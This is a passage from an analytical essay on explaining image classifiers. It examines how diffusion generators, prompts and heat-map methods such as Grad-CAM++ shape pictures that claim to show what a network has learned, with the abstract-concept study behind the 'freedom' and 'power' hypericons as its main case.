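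Content that goes against the generator's associations is better evidence. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that a captioning network, which writes a sentence about an image, would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees without any bird. The generator can draw birds, and if it tended to place them on branches, it would have added one. The researchers then used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network still reported a bird, confirming the fault that the generated images had suggested.

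### Steering a diffusion model

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses a network trained to predict the noise in an image to remove a little at a time, until an image remains after a few dozen rounds. In Stable Diffusion, a prompt steers every round. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network uses when it predicts the noise.

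A classifier can steer the process too. The most direct way adds its gradient to each denoising step:

direction = ∇log p(x) + s · ∇log p(c|x)

The first term comes from the diffusion model and points towards typical images. The second comes from the classifier and points towards images of class c, and s sets the balance between the two. Apart from the added noise, this is the combination that Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, with a much stronger model of images. But an ordinary classifier gives unreliable gradients on half-denoised images because it has learned from clean ones.

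Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, avoid the difficulty by judging only the finished image. They use a version of the denoising process with no randomness after the start, so that the whole sequence is one long calculation from its inputs to the image. The gradient of any objective can then flow back from the classifier through the image and through every denoising step. The search adjusts the starting noise and, separately for every step, the numbers that represent the prompt and those that represent an empty prompt. (SD-AM, the method behind the statue, instead denoises an image after the optimisation has ended.)

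The search starts from a text prompt. For a class, the prompt is "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. For a neuron, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, lists the objects it finds in the training images that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion draws each object, and the search starts from the object whose picture activates the neuron most. If the final picture still shows this object, the starting prompt may be the reason.

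The changes that occur during the search are more informative. In one experiment, Augustin and colleagues looked for images on which two classifiers disagree. One was a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet, and the other was CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. Starting from the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron", they raised CLIP's probability for that class and lowered the other network's. The waffle iron turned into waffles. "Steel arch bridge" led to stone bridges, and "wooden spoon" to a spoon on a wooden table. The prompt and the generator both favoured the intended object, so the departure from it must come from the classifiers. Augustin and colleagues then retrieved real images of waffles, arch bridges and spoons on wooden tables from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also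 labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

A second experiment started from photographs. Earlier work had identified a pattern of activations that contributes to the class "great white shark" without depending on a shark. Augustin and colleagues reconstructed a photograph of a fireboat with Stable Diffusion, changing the image to strengthen this pattern in the classifier. The surface of the water changed and the classifier's answer became "great white shark", although the boat was still in view and no part of a shark had appeared. Because most of the photograph stays the same, the comparison narrows down what the classifier responded to.

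Augustin and colleagues' user study evaluated counterfactuals, which are minimally changed versions of a photograph that the classifier assigns to a different class. Participants rated 76.0% of the new counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an older diffusion method, and found meaningful features of the target class in 81.3%, compared with 63.7%. They preferred the new version in 59.5% of cases and the older one in 18.1%. None of these questions tests whether the classifier uses the features shown. When the target is "cat", whiskers count as a meaningful feature even if the class score would be the same without them. To turn a dog into a cat, the procedure first replaces "dog" with "cat" in a description of the photograph, so Stable Diffusion has already drawn a cat before the classifier is involved. Augustin and colleagues note that the classifier often assigns low confidence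 to these initial images. This shows that the later optimisation contributes to the result, but not which of the cat's features it added.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) searches over words alone. BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The gradient runs back through all three models to a short list of numbers in front of the sentence, which bias BERT's guesses and are the only thing the search changes. The gradient was at first too weak to be useful, so the method also records which words have led to high activations on average and pushes BERT towards them. Finally, a vision-language model turns captions of the successful images into a written report on the classifier's behaviour.

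The search result is easy to read because it consists of ordinary words, but the classifier influences the picture only through the choice of those words. If the search selects "flag", the rest of the picture is whatever Stable Diffusion draws for a sentence containing that word. The search can hardly select a texture or colour pattern that has no short name. Carnemolla and colleagues call their method data-free because it needs none of the classifier's training images, but it does rely on the data used to train BERT, Stable Diffusion and the models that write the captions and the report.

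DEXTER compared its pictures with those of an earlier method, DiffExplainer, which adjusts the numerical form of the prompt without requiring real words. A hundred people recruited online saw pictures from both methods next to heat maps of the classifier on real images, and judged whether the pictures resembled the heat maps. DEXTER did better on meaning and context, DiffExplainer did better on shape, texture and colour, and DEXTER received fewer answers of "no similarity". The study measures perceived agreement between the pictures and the heat maps, so a picture could match the heat maps and still be wrong if they misrepresent what the classifier uses.

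### What generators leave out and what they add

A generator also has gaps, which limit what a picture can show. In the two-number example, suppose flag and statue are uncorrelated and the network responds equally to both, so that a = (1, 1). If the generator barely varies the amount of statue, with a variance of 0.01, the best image is (1, 0.01). This image shows almost no statue, although the network responds to it as strongly as to the flag.

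In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps in four generators: PixArt, Kandinsky and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and had each generator draw a new image from every caption. A separate vision network encoded the real and generated images, and a sparse autoencoder broke each encoding down into a few concepts from a list of 32,000. They scored each concept between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning that it was equally strong in both sets of images. They called concepts that scored below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated.

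The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The generators exaggerated palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which came out almost solid black. All four generators tended more towards omitting concepts than exaggerating them. Errors tended to be larger for rare concepts than for common ones, so unusual cultural symbols call for caution.

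Generators also differ from one another. The concept scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlate at 0.82, while the older version correlates at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three drew. Repeating a visualisation with an unrelated generator could therefore reveal some omissions. It may be less useful for detecting additions, because Bohacek and colleagues looked for concepts that only one generator exaggerates and found no clear case. All four generators were trained on LAION-5B, so a palm tree that appears in images from all of them could still have nothing to do with the classifier. The results also depend on the vision network and the autoencoder, which may themselves miss some concepts.

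When a prompt does not specify a culture, a generator still has to draw a particular building, face or costume. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens in such cases. They collected 7,932 images from 15 language regions and wrote two captions for each, one that only names the object and one that adds a word for the culture. They translated the captions into the local language and used them as prompts. Two vision-language models then had to identify the region from the generated picture. The models could also answer "unrecognisable", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

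When the prompt named only the object, the models identified the region for 23% of the pictures by AltDiffusion and 22% of those by PEA-Diffusion, two generators built for many languages. Adding the word for the culture raised these figures to 44% and 36%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the generators have the cultural knowledge but do not use it unless a prompt calls for it, and describe the default results as neutral or biased towards English-speaking culture. As evidence, they found a small set of units in PEA-Diffusion whose removal cut recognition from 36% to 8%, while removing as many random units left it at 33%. Of four other generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 did slightly better on object-only prompts, at 25%, and the rest did worse, down to 9% for Stable Diffusion XL. The lowest scores may partly reflect language, since a generator trained mainly on English captions may not understand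 a prompt in Thai or Polish.

A low score on such prompts is not always a mistake, since a metal box need not look Turkish just because the prompt is in Turkish. But even a harmless default adds something to the explanation that did not come from the classifier. If a picture for "power" shows a man in a suit, the suit may come from the classifier's training images or from the images that Stable Diffusion tends to produce for authority. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) cites a finding that another generator, DALL·E 2, showed people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "Director".

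Offert and Phan also describe how OpenAI, which makes DALL·E 2, responded. In July 2022 it announced a technique for producing more diverse images but did not explain it. A user, Andy Baio, then entered only the words "a sign that spells", and some of the signs in the pictures read "woman", "black" or "Asian". OpenAI had evidently been adding such words to people's prompts, and Offert and Phan point out that the model itself had not changed. In the next version, a language model openly rewrites the prompt before the generator receives it. Researchers who run Stable Diffusion on their own machines control the full prompt, but with a commercial service the prompt they record may not be the one that produced the picture.

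### Perceptual bias and the case against legible pictures

Some scholars of visual culture go further and argue that legible pictures misrepresent a classifier because they are legible. On their account, an ordinary classifier represents the visual world differently from people, relying heavily on texture and spreading each object over many units that also help represent other objects. They use the term "perceptual bias" for the difference between how the classifier represents images and how people assume it sees them. This bias is distinct from bias in the training data, and a more varied set of images would not remove it.

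On this view, the unreadable noise from the bare procedure shows the network most directly. Each constraint makes the picture more readable by moving it away from what the network represents. A generator moves it furthest, because something other than the classifier could account for any picture it produces. The more recognisable a picture is, the less informative it would therefore be about the classifier.

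These scholars suggest keeping the pictures and reading them as "technical metapictures". The American image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell used "metapicture" for a picture about pictures, one that makes a viewer think about how images and seeing work. His "hypericon", the word in the title of the paper by Martinez Pandiani and colleagues, is a metapicture that sums up a whole theory of knowledge. Read this way, a feature visualisation illustrates machine vision and its limits, but it is not a trace of the network in the way that a photograph is a trace of light.

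The argument relies too heavily on noise images. They are themselves unlike anything the network trained on, so they show little about how it responds to a photograph of a pepper.

A picture that is easier to read is not always less faithful. In the calculation above, the generator without a correlation is the better prior. It produces only a flag, and this picture is faithful and as easy to read as the one with the statue. In practice, the constraint method MACO produced pictures that were easier to read than older ones and also helped people predict what would activate a unit.

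Networks trained to resist adversarial changes, called robust networks, are a harder case for the argument that legibility must always come from outside the network, because they can yield legible pictures rather than noise without a generator. During this training, a program searches for the slight change to each image that would most mislead the network, and the network then learns from the changed image. This reduces the weights that let many invisible changes add up to a high score. The pixel gradient of a robust network contains more of the large shapes that people notice. Augustin and colleagues note that researchers have produced counterfactuals for robust classifiers by changing pixels directly. Evans's recognisable dogs and birds also came from a robust network, though his starting images carried some information from training photographs.

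A defender of the argument can answer that robust training changes the network, and is right that a legible picture of a robust classifier reveals nothing about an ordinary one. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust network assigned to a class with high confidence, while an ordinary network of the same design gave them a confidence of about zero. The objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Using a robust network to clean up the pictures of an ordinary one, as the older diffusion method in the user study did, therefore adds another prior. But a robust network's preference for shapes is in its weights, so when that network is the one being studied, a picture that shows shapes represents the preference correctly.

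The trade-off still holds for ordinary networks, the most common kind. When Augustin and colleagues increased the activation of a neuron that contributes to the class "fiddler crab", their picture showed more sand. An older method without a generator reached a higher activation with artificial patterns in which people recognise little. Both results are true of the neuron, but the readable one leaves something out. The argument is also right that legibility is not evidence about the classifier when a generator is involved, since Stable Diffusion makes recognisable images with or without one. Reading the results as metapictures helps prevent readers from mistaking them for snapshots of the network, but it treats everything in a picture alike. In the image (1, 0.8), re-scoring with the flag and the statue removed in turn shows that the flag raises the class score and the statue does not.

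## Pictures of freedom and power from a classifier of abstract concepts

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues used the classifier to make initial images, most of which were unreadable. Stable Diffusion then redrew each image without further input from the classifier. What the statue in the freedom picture can reveal about the classifier therefore depends on what the classifier had learned from its training images and how much of that survived the redrawing.

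### How an image comes to count as freedom

The training images come from ARTstract, a dataset that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues assembled for the study. It contains 16,166 artworks and advertisements in eight classes. A short list of words defines each class, namely its own name and these others:

| Class | Other words on its list |
|---|---|
| freedom | liberty, america |
| power | powerful, force |
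| fitness | running, exercise |
| comfort | soft, softness, cozy |
| danger | risk, peril |
| death | funeral, suicide, lethal |
| excitement | flavors |
| safety | security |

The lists come from the Ads Dataset, whose makers sorted 221 symbols in advertisements into 53 groups by how often they occurred together. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues compared these groups with a list of abstract concepts from cognitive science. They left out emotions and violence, which other researchers had already studied, and chose eight concepts.

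The Tate Gallery's catalogue of 70,000 artworks and the Ads Dataset both attach single-word tags to images, so an image entered a class if one of its tags was on the list. The other two sources contain sentences. Artemis has viewers' explanations of which emotion a painting arouses in them and why, and ArtPedia has descriptions of what a painting shows. An image from these sources entered a class if a sentence contained one of the words, regardless of context. A viewer who wrote that a dress looks soft would have put the portrait under comfort, and one who wrote that a caged bird has no freedom would have put the painting under freedom. ARTstract records how often the words occurred for each image, but the training, as the paper describes it, gives a single mention as much weight as ten.

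Mixing sources also creates possible shortcuts. "Flavors" makes sense as a sign of excitement almost only in food advertising. If the excitement images come mainly from advertisements and the death images mainly from paintings, a classifier can separate the two classes by telling print from brushwork. Advertisements also contain writing, sometimes perhaps the name of the class itself. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports this problem in a much larger collection of 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts. A fair number of the icons contained text that sometimes spelled the label, so the paper separates icons that consist mainly of the word from icons without it. Counting the sources and the visible text in each ARTstract class would show how much a classifier could rely on such shortcuts.

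### A classifier that is right two times in five

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues trained only the classification layer of VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50 on these images, leaving the other layers as ImageNet training had set them. In the standard VGG-16, the last layer receives 4,096 activations, so eight classes require 4,096 × 8 weights and eight constants, or 32,776 numbers. The remaining 134 million or so stay fixed. Anyone can use the study's code, in the public GitHub repository Hypericons-x-AbstractConcepts, to check which layers were trained. This is worth checking because widely used software groups the last three layers of VGG-16 under the name "classifier". Those layers hold almost 120 million weights, and training them all would have let the network form new combinations of ImageNet features for freedom.

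After 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the test images correctly and VGG-16 40.2%. VGG-16 reached 42.6% after 1,000 epochs. The test set was a tenth of the data, somewhere between about 670 and 1,600 images, so each figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points and the ranking of the three is not very secure. (The formula for accuracy printed in the paper cannot be the one behind these figures. With eight classes it would give 75% to a classifier that got every image wrong.)

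Guessing at random among eight classes would be right 12.5% of the time. Always naming the largest class is a fairer baseline, but the paper is inconsistent about which images it used. Its description of the set-up says the classifiers were trained on the whole dataset, in which some classes are much larger than others. The caption to its charts of which classes the models confuse refers to a balanced subset of 6,688 images, with no more than 1,000 per class. On that subset, always naming the largest class would be right at most 15% of the time, so the accuracy of 42.6% is almost three times the baseline.

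In the whole set the comparison is less favourable. Balancing removed 9,478 images from at most six classes, since seven classes of 1,000 would exceed the 6,688 images that remained. The largest class therefore had at least 1,000 + 9,478/6, or about 2,580 images, which is 16% of the total. Going by the totals alone, it could be as large as 65%. In a follow-up, *Stitching Gaps*, Martinez Pandiani, Lazzari and Presutti (2024) name comfort, death and power as classes with many images. If the removed images came equally from these three, each would make up about 26% of the whole set, and the classifier would still do clearly better than that.

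The follow-up also reports a lower score for VGG-16. It uses a version of ARTstract with 14,795 images in seven classes, without excitement, and scores each classifier by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of images assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class's images that the classifier finds. Macro F1 gives small classes the same weight as large ones. A small new network trained on VGG-16's features scored 0.23, compared with at most about 0.14 for random guessing. The 2023 study reported an F1 of 0.445 for its best classifier, but the two studies differ in data, training and averaging. In the 2023 results, recall equals accuracy for all three classifiers, as happens when classes are weighted by size. The classifier behind the pictures may therefore have been much weaker on its small classes than 42.6% suggests.

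The classifier's predictions were also low-confidence. If the reported test loss of 1.605 is the usual cross-entropy, the classifier gave the correct class a typical probability of e^−1.605, or about 0.20, compared with 0.125 for an even spread over eight classes.

Some of the classifier's apparent errors may not be errors, because an image can fit more than one concept. ARTstract labels Peter Paul Rubens's *The Hippopotamus and Crocodile Hunt* as danger, but a viewer could just as well have chosen power or death. In *AbsVis*, Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde collected 14,175 attributions of concepts to 675 images, an average of 21 per image, from people and two vision-language models. The people's attributions were more varied than the models'. The ARTstract paper is unclear on whether an image can belong to several classes, since it mentions "one or more" in one place and one out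 of eight in another. In *Seeing the Intangible*, a survey of the field, Martinez Pandiani and Presutti (2023) call the exact nature of such high-level tasks unclear.

A classifier with modest accuracy could still respond strongly to particular objects, missing most images of freedom but reacting to every American flag. But modest accuracy does make some classes poor candidates for a picture. All three classifiers often made errors on power. Each also had one class that accounted for most of its errors: danger for ResNet-50, excitement for VGG-16 after 100 epochs, and death for VGG-16 after 1,000. If the training was as described, the two versions of VGG-16 differ only in their last layer, so longer training changed what the class scores respond to.

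### From a class score to a finished picture

SD-AM, the team's name for their method, turns the class score into a picture as follows:

1. A software library called OmniXAI runs activation maximisation on the score of one class. The values that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues list for the number of rounds, the step size, the penalty, its strength and the treatment of waves and colours allow 240 different combinations. They chose among the results by eye.
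2. Stable Diffusion compresses the image. In its common versions, each block of 8 by 8 pixels, with 192 colour values, becomes four numbers. Very fine patterns may already disappear at this point.
3. The program mixes random noise into the compressed image.
4. Stable Diffusion removes the noise over a series of rounds, either without a prompt or with the name of the class as its prompt.
5. The generator turns the compressed result back into pixels.

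The paper describes the middle of this sequence only briefly. It treats the image from activation maximisation as a noisy image and removes the noise gradually, without giving a formula, a noise level or a random seed. Adding noise first, as in step 3, is the standard way of redrawing an existing image with Stable Diffusion. The formula is

z = √ᾱ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where z₀ is the compressed image, ε is random noise that the seed determines, and ᾱ sets how much of the image remains. At ᾱ = 1 the image is untouched and at ᾱ = 0 only noise is left.

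If ᾱ = 0.36, then z = 0.6z₀ + 0.8ε. If activation maximisation has produced a value of 1 at some position in z₀, a seed that gives noise of 0.5 there preserves the value (0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0), but a seed that gives noise of −1 reverses its sign (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

The denoising network now has to separate image from noise using only what it has learned about ordinary images. Suppose the mixture is 1.0 at a position where ordinary images would have about 0.4. The network then attributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the mixture to the image and the other 0.76 to noise. The true share of the noise was 0.4, so denoising also removes 0.36 of what activation maximisation put there to raise the class score. The real process spreads this over many rounds, but the generator still tends to correct whatever is unusual about images from activation maximisation.

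Omitting step 3 would not avoid this, because the generator would then treat irregularities in the starting image as the noise to remove. In any case, the process must have included some randomness, because the team got two different pictures of power from one starting image.

A prompt adds a further influence in every round. In standard use the network estimates the noise twice, with the prompt and with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference:

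estimate = e(empty) + s · [e("freedom") − e(empty)]

The program multiplies the change that the word "freedom" makes to the estimate by s, which is commonly 7.5.

In the generator searches of Nguyen and colleagues and of Augustin and colleagues, the classifier guides every change, so the finished picture at least scores highly. SD-AM uses the classifier only to produce the image at the end of step 1, and no later step measures or raises the class score. The statue could have a lower freedom score than the unreadable image it came from, or than a random painting, and the procedure would not detect it. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues judged the finished pictures by eye and report no class scores for them.

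They preferred a diffusion model to the older type of generator, which learns with a discriminator, itself a kind of classifier. They argue that a discriminator can push images towards being hard to classify for superficial reasons, such as their colours, whereas the difference between danger and power lies in what an image means. In their view, a diffusion model avoids this problem by design because it learns only to remove noise. This argument is not very convincing, because Stable Diffusion learned to compress and restore images partly with the help of a discriminator, and removing noise well also depends on knowing which colours usually occur together. In any case, the choice of generator matters less than the fact that the classifier no longer takes part once the generator starts.

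### The statue and the gym

For freedom, SD-AM produced a figure resembling the Statue of Liberty, and for fitness it produced pictures resembling a gym. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues say such typical images emerge especially when the generator is prompted with the class name.

The statue could come from the classifier. The freedom class includes everything tagged "america" or "liberty", and *Stitching Gaps* shows the Statue of Liberty among the training images for this class. ImageNet has no class for the statue, but it has classes for torches, pedestals and flagpoles, so the frozen layers probably contain features that the last layer could combine. Activation maximisation might then have produced an upright shape with a raised arm that Stable Diffusion could complete, even though it was too faint for a person to make out.

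The prompt and the generator would also be enough to produce such pictures without the classifier. In *Image Generation and Ratings for Abstract and Concrete Events*, Abdul Khaliq, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde compared four image generators on concepts such as patience and events such as speaking the truth. They point out that people see concrete objects in pictures of abstract things. The Statue of Liberty is an obvious choice for the prompt "freedom" because it is among the most photographed objects associated with the word.

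The statue is weaker evidence about the classifier the more often Stable Diffusion would draw one anyway. Suppose the prompt alone leads it to draw a statue half of the time, whatever the starting image, and that this rises to three quarters if the classifier responds to statues. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the classifier does or doesn't respond to them should then put the odds at only 3 to 2 that it does. If the prompt alone produced a statue only once in a hundred attempts, the same picture would raise the odds to 75 to 1. The study doesn't report this rate, so readers can't properly judge how strong the evidence is.

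The statue appeared with both versions of VGG-16, one trained for 100 epochs and the other for 1,000. This is not an independent replication, because the two versions share their training images and all of their frozen layers, and the prompt and generator were also the same. If the prompt produced the statue, it would appear with either classifier, so the agreement fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the statue reflects what the classifiers learned.

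Tracing the prompt would help only a little. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) maps each word of a prompt onto the picture using cross-attention, the part of Stable Diffusion that connects words with places in the image. For the freedom picture, such a map might cover the whole statue. It would show where the word had an influence, but not what would have appeared there without it.

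It is also unclear how much what a viewer sees in the pictures depends on the seed, on which pictures were selected, and on knowing the class name. The paper presents its prompted pictures as examples and does not report how many others the team made, or how many of those for freedom contained a statue.

For fitness, something recognisable appeared before Stable Diffusion was involved, so neither the prompt nor the generator can explain it. The 16 class visualisations cover eight classes and two versions of the classifier. In nearly all of them, Martinez Pandiani and colleagues found no clear object. The exception was fitness after 1,000 epochs, where some edges resemble a person playing with a ball.

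Chance and expectation could still explain why a viewer sees the class in some of the images. If a viewer who knows the class has a 5% probability of finding something fitting in any one abstract pattern, the probability of finding at least one match in 16 images is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. A better test would have people match the 16 images to the eight class names, since they would not know in advance which class to look for.

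The fitness example also shows how content can change between the class visualisation and the finished picture. The visualisation suggested a person with a ball, while the prompted pictures resemble a gym. Both fit the word "fitness", but a gym is what one would expect from a generator trained on web images. Many of ARTstract's images are paintings from before gyms were common, though its advertisements may well include some. If the classifier does respond to a body in motion, the finished picture has lost that evidence by showing a room instead.

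### Two pictures of power

For power, Martinez Pandiani and colleagues ran SD-AM without a prompt. They started from the class visualisation and increased the denoising strength in steps, which produced increasingly readable images. Two runs from the same starting image led to two different pictures. They report that both resemble real artworks from the power class in appearance and meaning. They consider this result crucial because they gave the generator no indication that the starting image was related to power.

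A picture made without a prompt is better evidence than the statue, because a prompt can't have supplied its subject. If the picture is recognisably about power, the connection must come through the starting image, from coincidence, or from the people who judged it.

The two sequences help separate some of these. Both used the same classifier, class and starting image, so any differences between the final pictures come from the random noise and how the generator transformed it. Only the features the pictures share could come from the classifier, and some of those may not. Activation maximisation tends to produce saturated colours and swirling textures, and a generator trained on many paintings may well turn such an image into a painting whatever the class.

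As the strength increases, the pictures become more readable but the classifier contributes less to them, a loss that the sequence itself does not show. In the formula above, ᾱ falls as the strength rises. If the compressed image and the noise vary equally, the image accounts for 36% of the variance in the mixture at ᾱ = 0.36 and for 4% at ᾱ = 0.04. The team similarly says that stronger denoising brings the picture closer to Stable Diffusion's own training images.

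The comparison with real artworks is weaker still. According to the caption, the team selected the artworks by hand because they resembled the generated pictures. In a large class, some resemblance is almost certain. If a generated picture has a 1 in 200 chance of resembling any given artwork, a class of 1,000 artworks would contain five matches on average, and the probability of at least one is above 99%. A search through the death class or the comfort class might have turned up equally good matches. A hand-picked set from a single class cannot show whether the generated pictures resemble artworks about power more than artworks about other concepts.

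It is also unclear which classifier the pictures represent. The paper says its explanations are of the best model, VGG-16 after 1,000 epochs, but the power sequence starts from the version trained for 100. Every version often failed on the power class. If the classifier learned to recognize power poorly, an accurate picture of what it learned should look somewhat wrong. A close resemblance to paintings that people associate with power is therefore a reason to suspect that the resemblance came from the generator.

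### Hypericons as a way of exploring

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues present SD-AM as exploratory rather than as a measurement. They concede that its images "do not reflect the perceptual topology of the analysed CNN", meaning how the network organises what it responds to. They write that Stable Diffusion replaces the parts that are hard to interpret with something that looks right to people. They hope later versions will keep the result readable while reducing Stable Diffusion's influence.

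Martinez Pandiani and colleagues defend the pictures for a different use, which they take from the media scholar Fabian Offert. In 2019 he proposed studying a large set of feature visualisations alongside the dataset that the network learned from. A scholar would look for motifs in the generated pictures, check the artworks for them, and move back and forth between the two. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues regard the pictures' subjectivity as an advantage for this purpose. A hypericon for freedom condenses the associations that certain people made with the word when they tagged a certain collection of images, and a historian of art can read it as a cultural document.

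A picture doesn't have to be faithful to be a source of ideas. Even if a statue came entirely from the prompt, it could lead someone to look for American symbols in the training images, which do contain them. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check.

But the suggestion has to be one that the researcher would not have had otherwise, and anyone who reads in the word list that "america" and "liberty" count as freedom can predict the Statue of Liberty before training a network. SD-AM is also likely to miss the associations most worth discovering, those peculiar to ARTstract, such as the link between excitement and flavors. Its generator, trained on billions of web images, draws its own usual picture of excitement, and the more it corrects the starting image, the less of such an association will remain.

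The same difficulty arises when hypericons are read as cultural documents. The statue may reflect a culture, but perhaps that of captioned web images more than that of the artworks and advertisements in ARTstract. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues also compare their pictures with hyperpop, an internet aesthetic of dissolving shapes and colliding fragments, and wonder whether both result from condensing too many images into one. The likeness is suggestive, but partly denoised images from Stable Diffusion often look fragmented with or without a classifier of abstract concepts.

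*Stitching Gaps*, by three of the same four authors, instead explains a model by retrieving the training images that the model represents as most similar to a test image. This method uses no generator, so it cannot add objects that the dataset lacks. The paper compares two kinds of representation. One comes from a vision transformer, which works from the pixels. The other comes from a knowledge graph of 1.9 million statements about the images, compiled from automatic captions and automatic detectors of objects, actions, colours, art styles and emotions. Used alone, the graph had a macro F1 of 0.22 in its basic form, about the same as VGG-16, and 0.27 in a refined form. The best combination of graph and transformer reached 0.33.

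Two of the examples concern freedom. For one test image, four of the five training images that the transformer represented as most similar were correctly labelled freedom, and they prominently showed the US flag. For the other, none of the transformer's five matches had that label, but the graph's matches did, and they showed the Statue of Liberty in a variety of styles. One might expect this from representations built on pixels, since the flag has the same stripes and colours nearly everywhere, while paintings of the statue have little in common except their subject.

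The graph's success with the statue may be partly due to the wording of captions. To keep the labels from leaking into the graph, the team removed every statement that contained the name of a class, such as "freedom". But "liberty" is only one of the words that define that class, so a caption mentioning the Statue of Liberty could have brought the word into the graph.

Two examples from a different network make one account of the freedom picture less obvious, though they prove nothing about VGG-16. VGG-16 also works from pixels, and if it resembles the transformer in this respect, its freedom score would respond more readily to the flag than to the statue, even though the finished picture shows the statue.

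## Heat maps on existing images, and whether they depend on the network

A heat map only adds colour to an existing image, so it cannot show an object that the image lacks. Its content therefore cannot come from a generator, a prompt or hand-written constraints. But everything recognisable in the result comes from the original image, so a heat map can look convincing even if the network contributed very little to it.

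### Gradient maps and guided backpropagation

The simplest heat map uses the same gradient as activation maximisation. For an image x and the class score a_c, it displays

E(x) = ∂a_c/∂x

and leaves the image as it is. For the two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ − x₂, the map is (3, −1) whatever the image. In a deep network the gradient varies with the image and mostly looks like noise.

Several methods are meant to make the map cleaner. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so if the gradient at the second pixel is −1, the image (0, 2) gets the map (0, −2). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.

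Guided backpropagation alters the gradient itself. To compute a gradient, a program works backwards from the class score, layer by layer. At a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, the ordinary gradient passes through if the neuron was active and stops if it was not. Guided backpropagation also stops it if the value arriving from above is negative:

R(below) = R(above) if the neuron is active and R(above) > 0, otherwise 0

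Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel classifier feeds one such neuron, and the class score is 3h₁ − h₂. For the image (1, 1), the gradient map is (3, −1) and the guided map is (3, 0), which omits the evidence against the class. A second class with the score 2h₁ − 5h₂ has the guided map (2, 0). The two guided maps are identical once they are rescaled to the same brightness range. In real networks, guided backpropagation gives crisp outlines that people find much easier to read than gradient maps.

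### Class activation maps and their resolution

Class activation mapping starts from a late layer instead of the pixels. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer. The original method, CAM, adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight for the class. This only works if the network averages each channel and feeds the averages straight into its last layer, which the standard VGG-16 does not do. Grad-CAM replaces the weight with an average gradient:

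α_k = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂a_c/∂A_k(i, j)

M(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Here Z is the number of positions, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. A position is bright if channels that raise the class score are active there.

Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients combine into a weight. It ignores negative gradients and weights positions unequally, using second and third derivatives, so that the map covers objects more completely and includes several instances of the same thing. In common implementations, the weight of a channel works out as

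w_k = Σᵢⱼ g⁺/(2 + g · S_k)

where g is the gradient at a position, g⁺ is the same number with negative values set to zero, and S_k is the sum of the channel's activations. Suppose one channel responds to a large banner with an activation of 1 at 20 positions, and another responds to a small flag with an activation of 1 at 2 positions. All these positions have a gradient of 1, and the rest have 0. On a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 positions, Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 20/196 = 0.10 and 2/196 = 0.01. The flag would be almost invisible beside the banner. Grad-CAM++ gives them 20/22 = 0.91 and 2/4 = 0.50, so both show up.

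VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The map therefore consists of 196 numbers, and software interpolates between them to colour 50,176 pixels. The smooth blobs make the finished picture look more precise than the calculation is. Some implementations take the activations after one more pooling step, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid with cells of 32 by 32 pixels.

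Pixels outside a bright cell can also affect its value. A neuron in this layer of VGG-16 receives input from a patch of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the image, although pixels near the centre of the patch usually have more influence than those near its edges.

### Freedom in Delacroix, comfort on a couch

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues tried several methods of this family by hand, chose Grad-CAM++ and applied it to the version of VGG-16 they had trained for 1,000 epochs. They computed maps for "freedom" on *Liberty Leading the People* and on two works derived from it, Frederic Bussiere's digital collage *Liberty Leading the People of Hong Kong* (2019) and Harcourt Romanticist's *Our Vantage*. The bright area lies over the flags and raised hands in all three. They take the emphasis on flags to suggest a link between freedom and "symbols of nationhood or political expression".

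If the maps are accurate, something in that area raises the freedom score. One cell of the 14 by 14 grid covers about 19 by 23 cm of Delacroix's 260 by 325 cm canvas. That is enough to include cloth, pole and smoky sky, so the map cannot separate them. The agreement between the three works adds little evidence that the network responds to the flag, because the later two rework Delacroix's composition. A network that responded to any tall shape held up against a pale background could mark the same place in each. A flag in an unrelated composition, or the same composition without a flag, would be a better comparison.

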